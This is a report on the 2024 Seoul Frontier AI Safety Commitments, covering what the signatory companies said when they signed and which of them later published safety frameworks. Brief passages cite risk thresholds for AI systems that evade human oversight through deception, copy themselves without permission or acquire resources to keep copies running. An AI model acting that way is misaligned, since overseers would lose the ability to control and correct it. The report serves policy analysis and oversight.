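# Company announcements on signing the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024, and what followed

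## What the companies agreed to in Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are eight voluntary promises about the most serious risks of advanced artificial intelligence. The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced them at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, together with the names of sixteen companies that had agreed to them. The summit was the second in a series of international meetings that began at Bletchley Park, in England, in November 2023. At Bletchley, 28 countries and the European Union endorsed a declaration that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". According to the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), South Korea also agreed there to co-host a small virtual summit within six months, and France agreed to host the next full one. According to *The AI Seoul Summit*, from the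 Washington think tank CSIS, President Yoon Suk Yeol and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak chaired an online session for leaders on 21 May, and digital ministers met in Seoul the next day.

Nine of the sixteen signatories are based in the United States: Amazon, Anthropic, Google (including Google DeepMind), IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Naver and Samsung Electronics are South Korean, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are from the United Arab Emirates, Cohere is Canadian, Mistral AI is French and Zhipu.ai is Chinese. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, considers the near-absence of Chinese firms a substantial limitation and reports that the organisers had approached several before the summit. According to MLex (2025), four more firms joined the list in February 2025, two of them Chinese.

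### The eight commitments

The only deadline is in the opening paragraph of the text. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in AGORA's database of AI policy documents, reproduces the text in full. The companies agree to develop and deploy their frontier models responsibly, in line with the eight commitments, and "to demonstrate how they have achieved this by publishing a safety framework" on severe risks before the summit in France. A safety framework is a company's public account of how it will assess and manage such risks. According to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), this was a new obligation for thirteen of the sixteen companies; the other three already had a framework. On a strict reading, the framework is evidence that a company is keeping the commitments, so publishing one does not fulfil the others.

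The companies also affirmed a list of existing good practices. They would attack their own models to find dangerous weaknesses (red-teaming), guard unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft, reward outsiders who report flaws, help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, and report publicly what their models can and cannot do. According to B360 Nepal's *AI companies make safety promise at Seoul summit* (2024), Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had signed up to voluntary safeguards brokered by the White House the year before. The Seoul list follows those closely, so little of it was new. The Seoul agreement added the numbered commitments, which fall under three "outcomes".

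The first outcome, managing risk, covers Commitments I to V. Under Commitment I, a company must assess the risks of its frontier models throughout their life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The assessment should consider what the model can do, where and how people will use it, and how well the safeguards work. It should also consider, "as appropriate", results from outside testers and from the government of the country where the company has its headquarters.

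Under Commitment II, each company will set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. It will also assess whether a model has crossed a threshold and monitor how close it is. The company should define the thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including its home government as appropriate, and align them with international agreements to which that government is a party. It should also explain how it decided on the thresholds and give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose an intolerable risk. The explanation and examples matter most to an outside reader, because a threshold such as "significant help with a biological attack" can mean almost anything until the company describes a case that would count. But all four conditions use the word "should", while the requirement to set thresholds uses "will", so a company could publish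 thresholds without reasons or examples and argue that it had done what it firmly committed to do.

A note to the text allows companies to base thresholds on model capabilities, estimates of risk, existing safeguards, the deployment setting or other factors, but it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." The commitments do not define "severe."

Under Commitment III, each company agrees to explain how it will choose and implement mitigations to keep risk within the thresholds, such as changing how the system behaves and securing unreleased model weights.

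Commitment IV applies when a model reaches a threshold. The company sets out in advance the explicit processes it will follow, which must allow further development and deployment only if the company assesses that the residual risk, meaning what remains after mitigation, would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" where mitigations "cannot be applied to keep risks below the thresholds". This is the strongest sentence in the document, and the two governments put it near the top of their announcement. It covers development as well as release, so a company that shelved a dangerous model's launch but kept training it would be in breach. But the company itself judges whether the residual risk is low enough.

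The promise to keep risks "below the thresholds" suits limits on risk better than limits on capability, which most companies had chosen. If a company limits the estimated chance of a mass-casualty attack, better safeguards can bring a model back under that limit. They cannot do the same for a limit on what the model knows how to do, because a filter that blocks dangerous questions does not make the model less capable. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier AI developers, proposed a solution in its *Issue Brief* on the components of safety frameworks. A company whose model is past a capability threshold may proceed if it has effective safeguards for capabilities at that level. If it has none, it commits to "appropriate action such as restricting further development and public deployment" until it does. This is workable but weaker than the Seoul commitment. The Forum's summary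 of the components lists a commitment to pause development *or* deployment to the public, which a company could honour by keeping the model in-house and continuing to develop it.

In Commitment V, the last under the first outcome, companies promise to keep investing in all of this and to take account of emerging standards and science. The second outcome, accountability, contains only Commitment VI, in which companies promise to adhere to I to V, review their internal governance, and assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources to the work.

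The third outcome is transparency. Under Commitment VII, companies provide public transparency on "the implementation of the above", meaning what they have done under I to VI. A framework describes intentions, so to satisfy VII a company would also have to publish something about the tests it ran, the results and the decisions that followed. A company may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, as instructions for getting round a safeguard would, or if it would divulge sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* identified this passage at the time as a limit on the whole transparency promise. The commercial exception leaves more room for interpretation, because the company itself weighs the harm to its business against the benefit to the public. As a partial remedy, companies should still give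 trusted actors, including their home governments, the information they cannot publish, "as appropriate", though outsiders cannot tell whether they do.

Under Commitment VIII, companies agreed to explain "how, if at all" governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing the company's risks, the adequacy of its framework and its adherence to it. A company that involves none of these groups can comply by saying so.

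### What a framework would need to contain

Larkfield, an invented company used here to illustrate Commitments I to IV, is training a general-purpose model and worries that the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Under Commitment I, Larkfield would state in its framework when it tests for this risk (for example, halfway through training and again before release), who runs the tests, and how much weight it gives to outside biologists' findings.

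Commitment II requires Larkfield to set a threshold. Larkfield decides that the model has crossed it if, in a controlled trial, people with no laboratory training who use the model draw up workable plans for producing a known pathogen twice as often as people who have only a search engine. It explains why it chose that ratio and whom it consulted. It also describes a situation it would find intolerable, such as the open release of a model that can guide a novice through every step that now requires an expert.

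For Commitment III, Larkfield lists its mitigations: filters on biological questions, fuller access only for vetted researchers, and security strong enough to stop a criminal gang from stealing the model weights. For Commitment IV, it names the executive who halts the release if a trial result exceeds the threshold. It also specifies the test that the safeguards must then pass, which might be forty hours of attacks by specialists without one usable answer. If the safeguards fail and Larkfield can't find better ones, it does not release the model and stops developing it.

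*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by a large group of experts, calls arrangements of this kind "if-then commitments", protocols that trigger a specific response once a model reaches a capability fixed beforehand. Larkfield's framework would be a good one by that standard. But the Seoul text would also have allowed the company to write "ten times as often" instead of "twice".

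### What the text leaves open

Within days, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks the safety policies of AI companies, went through the text paragraph by paragraph in a forum post, *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, to see which companies already complied. Stein-Perlman warned that such a check does not capture where the thresholds lie or whether the mitigations are sufficient, which are both crucial and "hard to evaluate or set commitments about". Stein-Perlman also regretted that the text does not cover internal deployment, a company's use of its own unreleased models, which may be risky when those models are used to develop AI.

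Governments planned to set their own thresholds. On 22 May, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union adopted the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024, "The World and Japan" Database). They intended to work with companies and researchers to identify the level at which risks become severe, with proposals to follow before the summit in France. They gave examples that are not in the companies' commitments: a model that meaningfully assists non-state actors in acquiring chemical or biological weapons, or one that can evade human oversight through deception or by copying itself without permission. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, said in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* that companies would set thresholds "beyond which they won't release their models" and countries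 would set thresholds "where risks become severe". China took part in the discussions but did not sign, so Zhipu.ai was the only signatory whose home government had not joined the plan.

Governments did not deliver their part, a common set of risk thresholds. When Britain's AI Safety Institute, a state body that tests advanced models, invited papers for a conference in November 2024, it was still asking "Who should set thresholds and why?" (AISI, *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks*). In January 2026, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* reported that no authoritative and universally accepted set existed. There has therefore been no common standard against which to compare each company's thresholds.

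Under the commitments, companies' approaches "may evolve in the future" because the science is young, provided the companies publish the changes and their reasons. Read narrowly, this lets a company improve its tests or redraw a threshold. But the clause refers to the approaches "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", which include the promise to stop in paragraph IV. A company that wanted to weaken that promise could argue that it only had to publish the change and its reasons.

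The commitments apply only to frontier AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". This threshold rises with every release by a leading laboratory, so a signatory that falls behind may have no model they cover, though it would still have to publish the framework it promised. The issue came up from the start, when the AI Safety Institute asked in its call for papers what support would help companies "yet to produce a frontier AI system".

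Nobody enforces the commitments. The text provides for no inspector, complaints procedure or penalty, and sets no date for a review after the French summit. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international report on AI safety, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. There was already some reason to doubt voluntary promises. Computer Weekly cited a Politico report from April 2024 that three of the four developers that had agreed at Bletchley to let the British institute test their models before release had yet to do so. When Computer Weekly asked the UK's technology department when it would push for mandatory rules, the department said the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

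### The Seoul AI Business Pledge

On 22 May, a day after the Commitments, fourteen companies announced a separate pledge. The *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024), in "The World and Japan" Database, covers responsible development, innovation and the fair sharing of AI's benefits. Its signatories commit to sound internal risk management and to work on watermarks for AI-generated content. They also commit to keep investing in state-of-the-art models, collaborate with small firms and start-ups, foster talent (for example, through internships) and launch services for socially vulnerable people. The pledge does not require them to set thresholds, publish a framework or meet a deadline, and it includes no promise to stop developing or deploying a model.

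Eight companies signed both the Commitments and the Pledge: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and Samsung Electronics. Adobe, Kakao, KT, LG AI Research, Salesforce and SK Telecom signed only the Pledge, as did Cisco, which joined that August. Amazon, Meta, Mistral AI, xAI and the other four original signatories of the Commitments did not sign the Pledge.

The overlap in names is one reason people confuse the Pledge with the Commitments, and the setting is another. The companies announced the Pledge at the AI Global Forum, which was formally a separate conference, but CSIS notes that it shared its location and most of its participants with the summit. The Pledge's signatories also "recognize" the Commitments by name and undertake to work in line with them, which can look like signing them. The Korea Times' *Global tech giants call for responsible AI development at Seoul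 forum* kept the two lists separate, but other coverage made them harder to tell apart. Aletihad's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024), about the Commitments, and The Jakarta Post's *Leading AI firms pledge responsible tech development* (2024), about the Pledge, both begin with "More than a dozen of the world's leading artificial intelligence firms". Taipei Times (2024) covered both in a single report. The distinction matters to anyone checking who kept their word, because LG AI Research and Adobe never agreed to the Paris deadline and so cannot have missed it.

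## What each company said when it signed

When the UK government announced the Commitments on 21 May 2024, it published a statement from each of thirteen signatories. It quoted nobody from Mistral AI, Naver or Samsung Electronics, although Naver's founder and Samsung's chairman addressed the summit that day. None of the thirteen people quoted mentioned thresholds, the promise to stop or the deadline for publishing a safety framework. Reid Hoffman of Inflection AI and Nick Clegg of Meta mentioned the next summit, but not as a deadline. The people quoted from IBM, Meta, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai did not refer to the Commitments.

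The trade press, by contrast, emphasized the pledge to halt development. AWSInsider's *Amazon Joins Microsoft, Google in Putting Limits on Its AI Tech* opened with Amazon's pledge "to kill development of new AI systems" that cross a risk threshold, then quoted an Amazon statement that does not include the pledge. ITPro headlined its article *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development*.

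Short quotations for a government press release are weak evidence of what a company intends, because a lawyer with room for only three sentences will rarely mention the commitment that might later prevent a product launch. The omissions still matter to anyone who later wants to hold a signatory to its word, because in most cases they can cite only the joint text, not statements about it from the company's own executives.

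### The three companies that already had a framework

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published a safety framework before the summit, so the promise to publish one asked little of them.

Anthropic's policy was the oldest. The changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) dates the first version to 19 September 2023, eight months before Seoul. *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes that first version as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable, which is very close to Commitment IV.

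Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), published the day before the summit, explains how the policy worked. Anthropic would name "Red Line Capabilities", abilities that would make a future model too dangerous to store or deploy under the company's existing precautions. It tested a new model for them before release if the model had taken four times as much computing power to train as the last one tested, and it retested its most capable model every three months. If the tests could not rule out a red-line capability, Anthropic would treat the model as having it and require stricter safeguards, called the ASL-3 Standard. The company committed to pause training or deployment if necessary until it could apply those safeguards.

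Anthropic was still developing that standard in May 2024. It was designing the safeguards to stop criminals and other non-state groups from stealing or misusing a model, and acknowledged that they would not stop a state. The company also admitted weaknesses in the policy. Parts of the original text were ambiguous. Deciding in advance which test results would count as failing protected staff from commercial pressure to relax the criteria, but could produce "somewhat crude or arbitrary thresholds". Testers also could not guarantee that they had found everything a model could do.

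Little of this was in the press release. Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, mentioned "rigorous policies", extensive red teaming and work with outside experts, but did not name the policy or refer to the commitment to pause. Anthropic ended its own post by saying it hoped more companies would adopt frameworks.

OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023 (OpenAI, 2023), and it was still in beta when the summit opened. The framework limited both the development and the deployment of models according to their risk. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI (2024) repeated in a post on its site that it would not release a new model that scored above "Medium" risk until safeguards had brought the score back to "Medium". Because OpenAI scored the risk that remained after mitigation, its rule fitted the Seoul wording better than a limit on capability would. A Safety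 Advisory Group reviewed the test reports and made recommendations, the company's leadership decided, and the board oversaw the decisions.

OpenAI was unusual in mentioning the pledge to publish frameworks. Its post welcomed the pledge as a commitment to publish documents like its existing Preparedness Framework, but gave no date. The post also left out the part of the promise to stop that covers development. In the press release, Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, also linked the pledge to the Preparedness Framework. She added that OpenAI was "particularly glad" about the emphasis on "refining approaches alongside the science", a reference to the clause on revising the frameworks. Alongside that remark, an AFP report in Space Daily noted that OpenAI had confirmed days earlier that it had disbanded its team on the long-term dangers of advanced AI.

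Google DeepMind had published its framework four days before it signed. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) said the company would first identify the ways a model could cause severe harm, then work out the minimum ability a model needed to play a part in each, which it called a Critical Capability Level. The company would run "early warning" tests often enough to get notice before a model reached a level, and apply a mitigation plan once the tests gave a warning.

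The document ran to six pages and listed seven capability levels across autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. For example, a model would reach the first autonomy level if it could acquire resources by itself and use them to keep extra copies of itself running on rented hardware. Google DeepMind planned to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective computing power and after every three months of fine-tuning. These details come from a critical forum post, *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*.

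That verdict has some merit. Dragan and colleagues called the framework exploratory and did not aim to implement it fully until early 2025. They planned to weigh "the overall balance of benefits and risks" when choosing mitigations, and their announcement contained no commitment to pause like Anthropic's. A company that weighs benefits against risks may go ahead with a model that a fixed limit would have stopped.

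Tom Lue, Google DeepMind's general counsel and head of governance, said in the press release that the Commitments would help establish best practices. The day before, in *Looking ahead to the AI Seoul Summit*, Lue (2024) had written that the company wanted governments to agree on methods for testing models and frameworks for managing risk, and to give the international scientific report on AI safety a permanent role, loosely modelled on the UN's climate panel. Lue also hoped the summits would prevent "a patchwork of national testing and governance regimes".

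These frameworks have since changed. OpenAI replaced its beta version in April 2025 with *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). Google DeepMind (2025) revised its framework that September and again in April 2026, and Anthropic's version 3.4 took effect in July 2026.

### Companies that spoke of a framework to come

Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection AI, came closest to making a public promise in the press release. Hoffman said "We look forward to discussing our safety framework alongside other companies" at the French summit, but did not make clear whether Inflection had begun to write one. Hoffman was also the only company speaker to describe the risks as severe.

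Kiril Evtimov, chief technology officer of the Abu Dhabi company G42, said that "by committing to rigorous safety frameworks and transparent governance" the signatories were helping to make AI benefit everyone. In this remark he acknowledged the obligation but did not say what G42 would do to meet it. *UAE developers join Google and Microsoft in global AI safety pledge* (Stickings, 2024) reported that G42 had received $1.5 billion from Microsoft the month before. No post by G42 itself from that May is known, but the company cited its Seoul signature when it published a framework in February 2025 (G42, 2025).

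In its release of 22 May, Naver promised to launch a "NAVER AI Safety Framework" in June, the earliest date any of the companies gave and about eight months before the Paris summit. But the release does not mention the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and Naver's founder, Lee Hae-jin, presented the framework as a more specific version of the company's existing ethics principles.

Lee's idea of safety also differed from the one in the Seoul text. In the speech to the summit, Lee argued that a search engine offers many results, whereas an AI system usually gives one answer, and that this matters most for children and teenagers. Lee warned that if a few systems came to dominate, their answers would shape how the next generation understood history. Lee quoted the slogan "Who controls the past controls the future" from George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and called for many models, each familiar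 with its own region's culture. The argument also suited Naver's business, since the company offered to help countries build such "sovereign AI". The concern is reasonable, but it is hard to see how anyone would set a threshold for it, or what a company would stop doing on reaching one.

### General endorsements

David Zapolsky, Amazon's general counsel and head of global public policy, was "proud to endorse" the Commitments and saw them as the culmination of several years' work on global norms. He agreed that companies should be open about how they manage the risks of frontier models and how they are "honoring their global commitments". This fairly paraphrases the transparency promise in Commitment VII, and none of the thirteen came closer to inviting a check on their company's conduct.

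Zapolsky returned to the subject in an article on Amazon's website, which PYMNTS's *Amazon Calls for Development of Global Rules for Responsible AI* dates to 22 July. The article listed the Seoul summit among several efforts that followed Amazon's 2023 White House commitments, and wrongly placed the first summit in the United States instead of at Bletchley. Amazon cited two measures as evidence that it was keeping its global commitments: invisible watermarks on generated images, and more than ten "service cards" that describe the limits of its AI products for customers. Both fall under the good practices that the Seoul text lists before its numbered commitments. Amazon did not mention thresholds or a safety framework of its own.

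Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called the Commitments "an important acknowledgement of how safety frameworks must help to address risks" at the frontier. He did not say that Microsoft would publish a safety framework. Like Makanju, he stressed revision, saying that the industry must keep adapting its policies and frameworks to science and to what society expects.

Microsoft had internal rules when it signed. Its response to the Bletchley summit had described a review of each model as it would work inside a product, with checks on the safeguards before release, and a Responsible AI Council under Smith and the company's chief technology officer. AWSInsider counted Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard among the safety requirements that many signatories already had. These arrangements could feed into a framework, but a council that decides case by case does not replace thresholds published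 in advance. Microsoft's Korean office had asked for something closer to the Seoul text before the summit, when its area vice president, Willy Cho, urged governments, companies and academics in *New Digital Order* to adopt policies for identifying, assessing and managing the risks of highly capable models.

Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, said that "effective regulation coupled with corporate accountability" would let business and society benefit from AI. She said IBM was continuing its commitment to responsible development through the summit.

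Peng Zhang, chief executive of Zhipu.ai, said that artificial general intelligence "holds the promise of transforming numerous aspects of our lives" and spoke of the need for strong safety measures to align AI with human values, but he did not say what Zhipu would do differently. There is no known post from Zhipu itself. Zhipu's signature had some diplomatic importance because it was the only Chinese signatory. Singer reports that it ranked third in market share among China's providers of language models to businesses.

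### Companies with other priorities

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, promoted open models, whose weights anyone can download. He said Meta had launched Llama 3 and accompanying open-source safety tools since the Bletchley summit, and that wider access was the way to "deliver value to the most people possible". He wanted "continued streamlining of international initiatives" from the next summit. In a separate statement on joining the Frontier Model Forum, he spoke of sharing best practices to keep Meta's models safe.

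The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi makes the Falcon models. Its chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, said the institute believed in trustworthy AI and was committed to releasing its language models as open source.

The Commitments don't forbid open release, but open release makes the promise to stop harder to keep. If a company offers a model only through its own servers, it can add a filter or withdraw the model if it discovers a danger. Once it has published the weights, it can't do either for copies that others hold. A developer of open models therefore has to be confident about the residual risk before release and assume that some users will remove the safeguards. Neither Clegg nor Aaraj addressed this.

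Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, thanked the two governments for developing a framework on frontier risks. Gomez was encouraged that Britain and the industry had turned since Bletchley to "the most pressing concerns", naming misinformation, data security, bias and keeping humans in the loop. Gomez said companies should consider every possible risk but put most effort into those most likely to cause problems. These priorities are sensible for Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, but they are nearly the opposite of those in the Seoul text, which concentrates on severe harms even if they are unlikely.

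Samsung's position has to come from the video address its chairman, Lee Jae-yong, gave to the leaders' session. Daum's *Global leaders vow to promote safe, inclusive AI at Seoul summit* (2024) names Samsung among eleven private-sector participants. "Minimizing the misuse and maximizing the benefits of AI must be a global conversation," Lee said, in The Korea Times's English text. According to The Asia Business Daily's *JY Attending AI Seoul Summit*, Lee then discussed Samsung's training for young people, its low-power chips and its plans to build AI into its products. MediaPen, working from Samsung's account, reported much the same speech and added details about smartphones and a household robot. No report has Lee mentioning a framework, a threshold or that Samsung had signed anything.

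xAI, Elon Musk's company, was alone in sending an adviser rather than an executive or founder. Dan Hendrycks, its safety adviser, said the Commitments showed that major AI companies agreed on basic safety standards, which "helps lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation". Montgomery was the only other company speaker in the press release to mention regulation, and did so in general terms. Hendrycks and Lue wanted different sequels: for Hendrycks the pledge prepared the way for national laws, while Lue hoped that international agreement would keep national regimes from multiplying.

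There is no known statement by Mistral AI from the time.

### First reactions from outside

The UK government also quoted nine people from outside the signatory companies and the two governments, and three of them made points the companies had left out. Bengio welcomed the promise to stop, but not as a substitute for regulation. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, was "excited to see many parties agreeing to set out such red lines". Yi Zeng, who directs the Center for Long-term AI in China, asked that thresholds be "interoperable", so that each company's limits would protect people beyond its own users.

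Other experts told ITPro that promises on AI safety would go only so far, and renewed their calls for stronger legislation.

Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, expected the Commitments to help the public judge "whether individual companies are doing enough for safety". Zach Stein-Perlman partly thought the pledge was amazing, and about the best possible unless every company adopted the same specific policy, but doubted that anyone would read the frameworks closely enough for the public to judge them. In Stein-Perlman's view, people paid almost no attention to what the existing frameworks contained or whether companies followed them. They noticed only that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had safety plans and other companies did not, so they might not notice if a signatory published something basically meaningless. Most of the sixteen signatories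 did not employ anyone who worked on testing for dangerous capabilities, and Stein-Perlman thought OpenAI was not yet complying with the framework it had adopted five months earlier.

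## Which companies published a safety framework

As of December 2025, METR, the non-profit that tests frontier models, counted twelve of the twenty signatories as having published a frontier safety policy (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). No additions are known since then. Ten of the twelve signed in Seoul. The other two, Magic (a start-up that builds coding models) and the chip maker NVIDIA, joined later, as did the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI, which have published no framework.

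The table lists companies in order of first publication, with an asterisk for those that joined after Seoul.

| Company | Document | First version | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 19 September 2023 | Published before Seoul |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 18 December 2023 | Published before Seoul |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework | 17 May 2024 | Published before Seoul |
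| Naver | AI Safety Framework | June 2024 | Published |
| Magic* | AGI Readiness Policy | July 2024 | Published |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | February 2025 | Published |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | 6 February 2025 | Published |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | February 2025 | Published |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | February 2025 | Published |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | February 2025 | Published |
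| xAI | Risk Management Framework | February 2025 (draft) | Published; finished version dated 20 August 2025 |
| NVIDIA* | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | Early 2025 | Published |
| Samsung Electronics | AI Safety Framework | February 2025 | Covers on-device AI only; no severe-risk thresholds |
| IBM | Summary of existing governance practices | None | No severe-risk framework |
| Inflection AI | None | None | No known framework |
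| Mistral AI | None | None | No known framework |
| Technology Innovation Institute | None | None | No known framework |
| Zhipu.ai (now Z.ai) | None | None | No known framework |
| MiniMax* | None | None | No known framework |
| 01.AI* | None | None | No known framework |

### From Seoul to the Paris deadline

Naver published its framework in June 2024, as it had promised. The framework covers loss of human control over an AI system and misuse, such as making biochemical weapons. To guard against loss of control, Naver aims to evaluate its systems every three months, or sooner if their performance has grown sixfold. The framework includes conditions for withholding a release, but METR found no capability thresholds or conditions for halting development in it.

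Magic published its policy in July. It describes four dangers, including cyberattacks and models that copy themselves, with "illustrative" capability levels for each. Magic had not yet written the detailed tests for those levels, but committed to developing them before it deployed frontier coding models.

Most of the others waited until the last days before the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon all published their frameworks early that month.

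G42 announced the most elaborate arrangements for checking its own conduct. It set up a four-person governance board, promised internal audits and an annual external review, and said it would publish a transparency report. The non-profits METR and SaferAI helped draft the framework. One of its biological thresholds is reached when a model enables someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a weapon. The company's announcement also mentioned thresholds for autonomous decision-making, but the framework initially lists only two capabilities to monitor, biological threats and offensive cybersecurity.

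Microsoft's framework tracks three capabilities: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; and advanced autonomy, including the ability to do AI research. Microsoft rates a model low, medium, high or critical on each. On weapons, a model is "medium" if it gives some help to an expert with a doctorate who is working on a known threat, "high" if it gives meaningful help to someone with an ordinary science education, and "critical" if it significantly lowers the barriers for a person with little skill. Microsoft chose qualitative thresholds because they are more flexible across models and settings, but assessors could disagree about what counts as "meaningful".

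Amazon sets Critical Capability Thresholds for weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations and automated AI research. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the company says it tests its frontier models during training, before deployment and before any major update, and adds safeguards before deploying a model that has reached a threshold. As an example, it says that Nemesys Insights, a specialist firm, assessed the weapons risk of its Nova Premier model and METR assessed the model's ability to automate AI research. Few of the new publishers offered anything as concrete. But METR found that Amazon's framework sets conditions for halting deployment but not development, and Commitment IV covers both.

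Under its framework, Meta will stop developing a model that reaches the critical threshold if no mitigation works. The threshold is narrow because it applies only where the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A model that gave a determined attacker only what they could get elsewhere would not meet it.

Cohere's framework follows the priorities its chief executive set out in May 2024. It covers malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. METR found no capability thresholds or halting conditions in it. NVIDIA also lists discrimination as a risk, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and manipulation. It assigns each model to a risk category based on the model's capabilities, intended use and autonomy.

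xAI had only a draft to show at the deadline. The draft applied to unspecified future models that xAI had not begun to develop, and the company said it would publish a revised version within three months. May came and went without one. The finished Risk Management Framework bears the date 20 August 2025, according to an evidence sheet from the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. Even a generous reader would have to call this a late delivery, since a draft about models nobody was building demonstrates very little. The finished version covers malicious use and loss of control and has numerical thresholds, which most of its rivals lack. But its opening page describes them as thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize".

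By METR's count, nine of the original sixteen companies had a framework by the time of the summit, or ten with xAI's draft. METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the twelve documents it lists; those from Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA have none. A company may base its thresholds on other things, so this is not automatically a breach. But it means a company can be listed as having published a framework without having said which capabilities would make it treat a model as too dangerous.

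METR, which keeps a public index of the documents called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, also has closer ties to some of these companies than is ideal for that role. It helped G42 write its framework and tested a model for Amazon. METR notes in the index that listing a document is not an endorsement of its substance.

### Samsung and IBM

Samsung published its five-page *AI Safety Framework* in the month frameworks were due. It covers AI that runs on consumer devices such as phones, and it sets out two processes. In the first, staff check the quality and privacy of training data and keep records of each dataset and model. In the second, they score each model on public benchmarks for toxicity, bias, truthfulness and reliability, and a red team attacks it in an isolated test environment. If the tests expose a weakness, the developers may retrain the model or pick a safer one, and the evaluators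 then test again.

This is a reasonable quality-control procedure for a phone maker. It sets no thresholds for severe risk, does not cover weapons or loss of control, and does not specify a point at which Samsung would abandon a model. The closest it gets to the Seoul text is the choice of a safer model, which is a decision about which product to ship.

Samsung presents its AI Safety Framework as fulfilling the Seoul AI Business Pledge rather than the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. *Implementing our AI Ethics Principles*, a Samsung web page last updated in June 2026, says that the company joined the pledge in May 2024 and fulfilled its commitments under it at the Paris summit, "including the announcement of its AI Safety Framework". This is odd, because only the Frontier AI Safety Commitments asked for a framework, and the page leaves them out of its account of Samsung's summit record. Samsung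 may have confused the two texts, or it may have preferred to be measured against the easier one. Either way, the safety document it published is not the one it promised under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

According to METR, IBM summarised its existing AI governance practices but did not publish a framework for severe risks. A summary of existing practices does not fulfil Commitment II.

Excluding Samsung and IBM from the twelve publishers is partly a matter of judgement, since Cohere's framework also has no capability thresholds and METR counts it. But Cohere's framework covers its frontier models and includes measures to protect their weights from theft, so it at least addresses the subject the Seoul text required. Including Samsung and IBM would bring the total to fourteen out of twenty.

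### The six without a framework

None of the six remaining companies is known to have explained why it did not publish.

Inflection AI had spoken of its own framework in May 2024. Most of its staff, including its chief executive, had already left for Microsoft that March, and the company had turned from building a rival to ChatGPT to selling AI to businesses. It may no longer have had a frontier model to write about. The same could be true of the Technology Innovation Institute, though G42, also based in Abu Dhabi, published its framework in time. But a company without a frontier model could still have said so in a short framework and set out what it would do if that changed. METR offers a sample text for this purpose, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*.

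In December 2024, the three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, were among seventeen companies that signed a different set of commitments in China, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). MiniMax and 01.AI signed under their registered Chinese names. The seventeen companies agreed to appoint a leader responsible for safety, test models before release, protect data and infrastructure, disclose their safety measures and fund research. They also agreed to define "realistic safety risk baselines", which sound somewhat like thresholds.

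The Chinese pledge resembles the Seoul Commitments but omits their hardest parts, since it neither requires companies to publish a framework nor includes a promise to halt a model. Singer considers red lines the core of the Seoul Commitments and suggests that they may have looked too restrictive in China when the government wanted to signal that it welcomed AI. The Chinese text goes further on data security and open-source models, which matter more to Chinese developers. The domestic pledge can therefore explain some of these companies' safety work, but it does not fulfil the promise they made to the British and South Korean governments.

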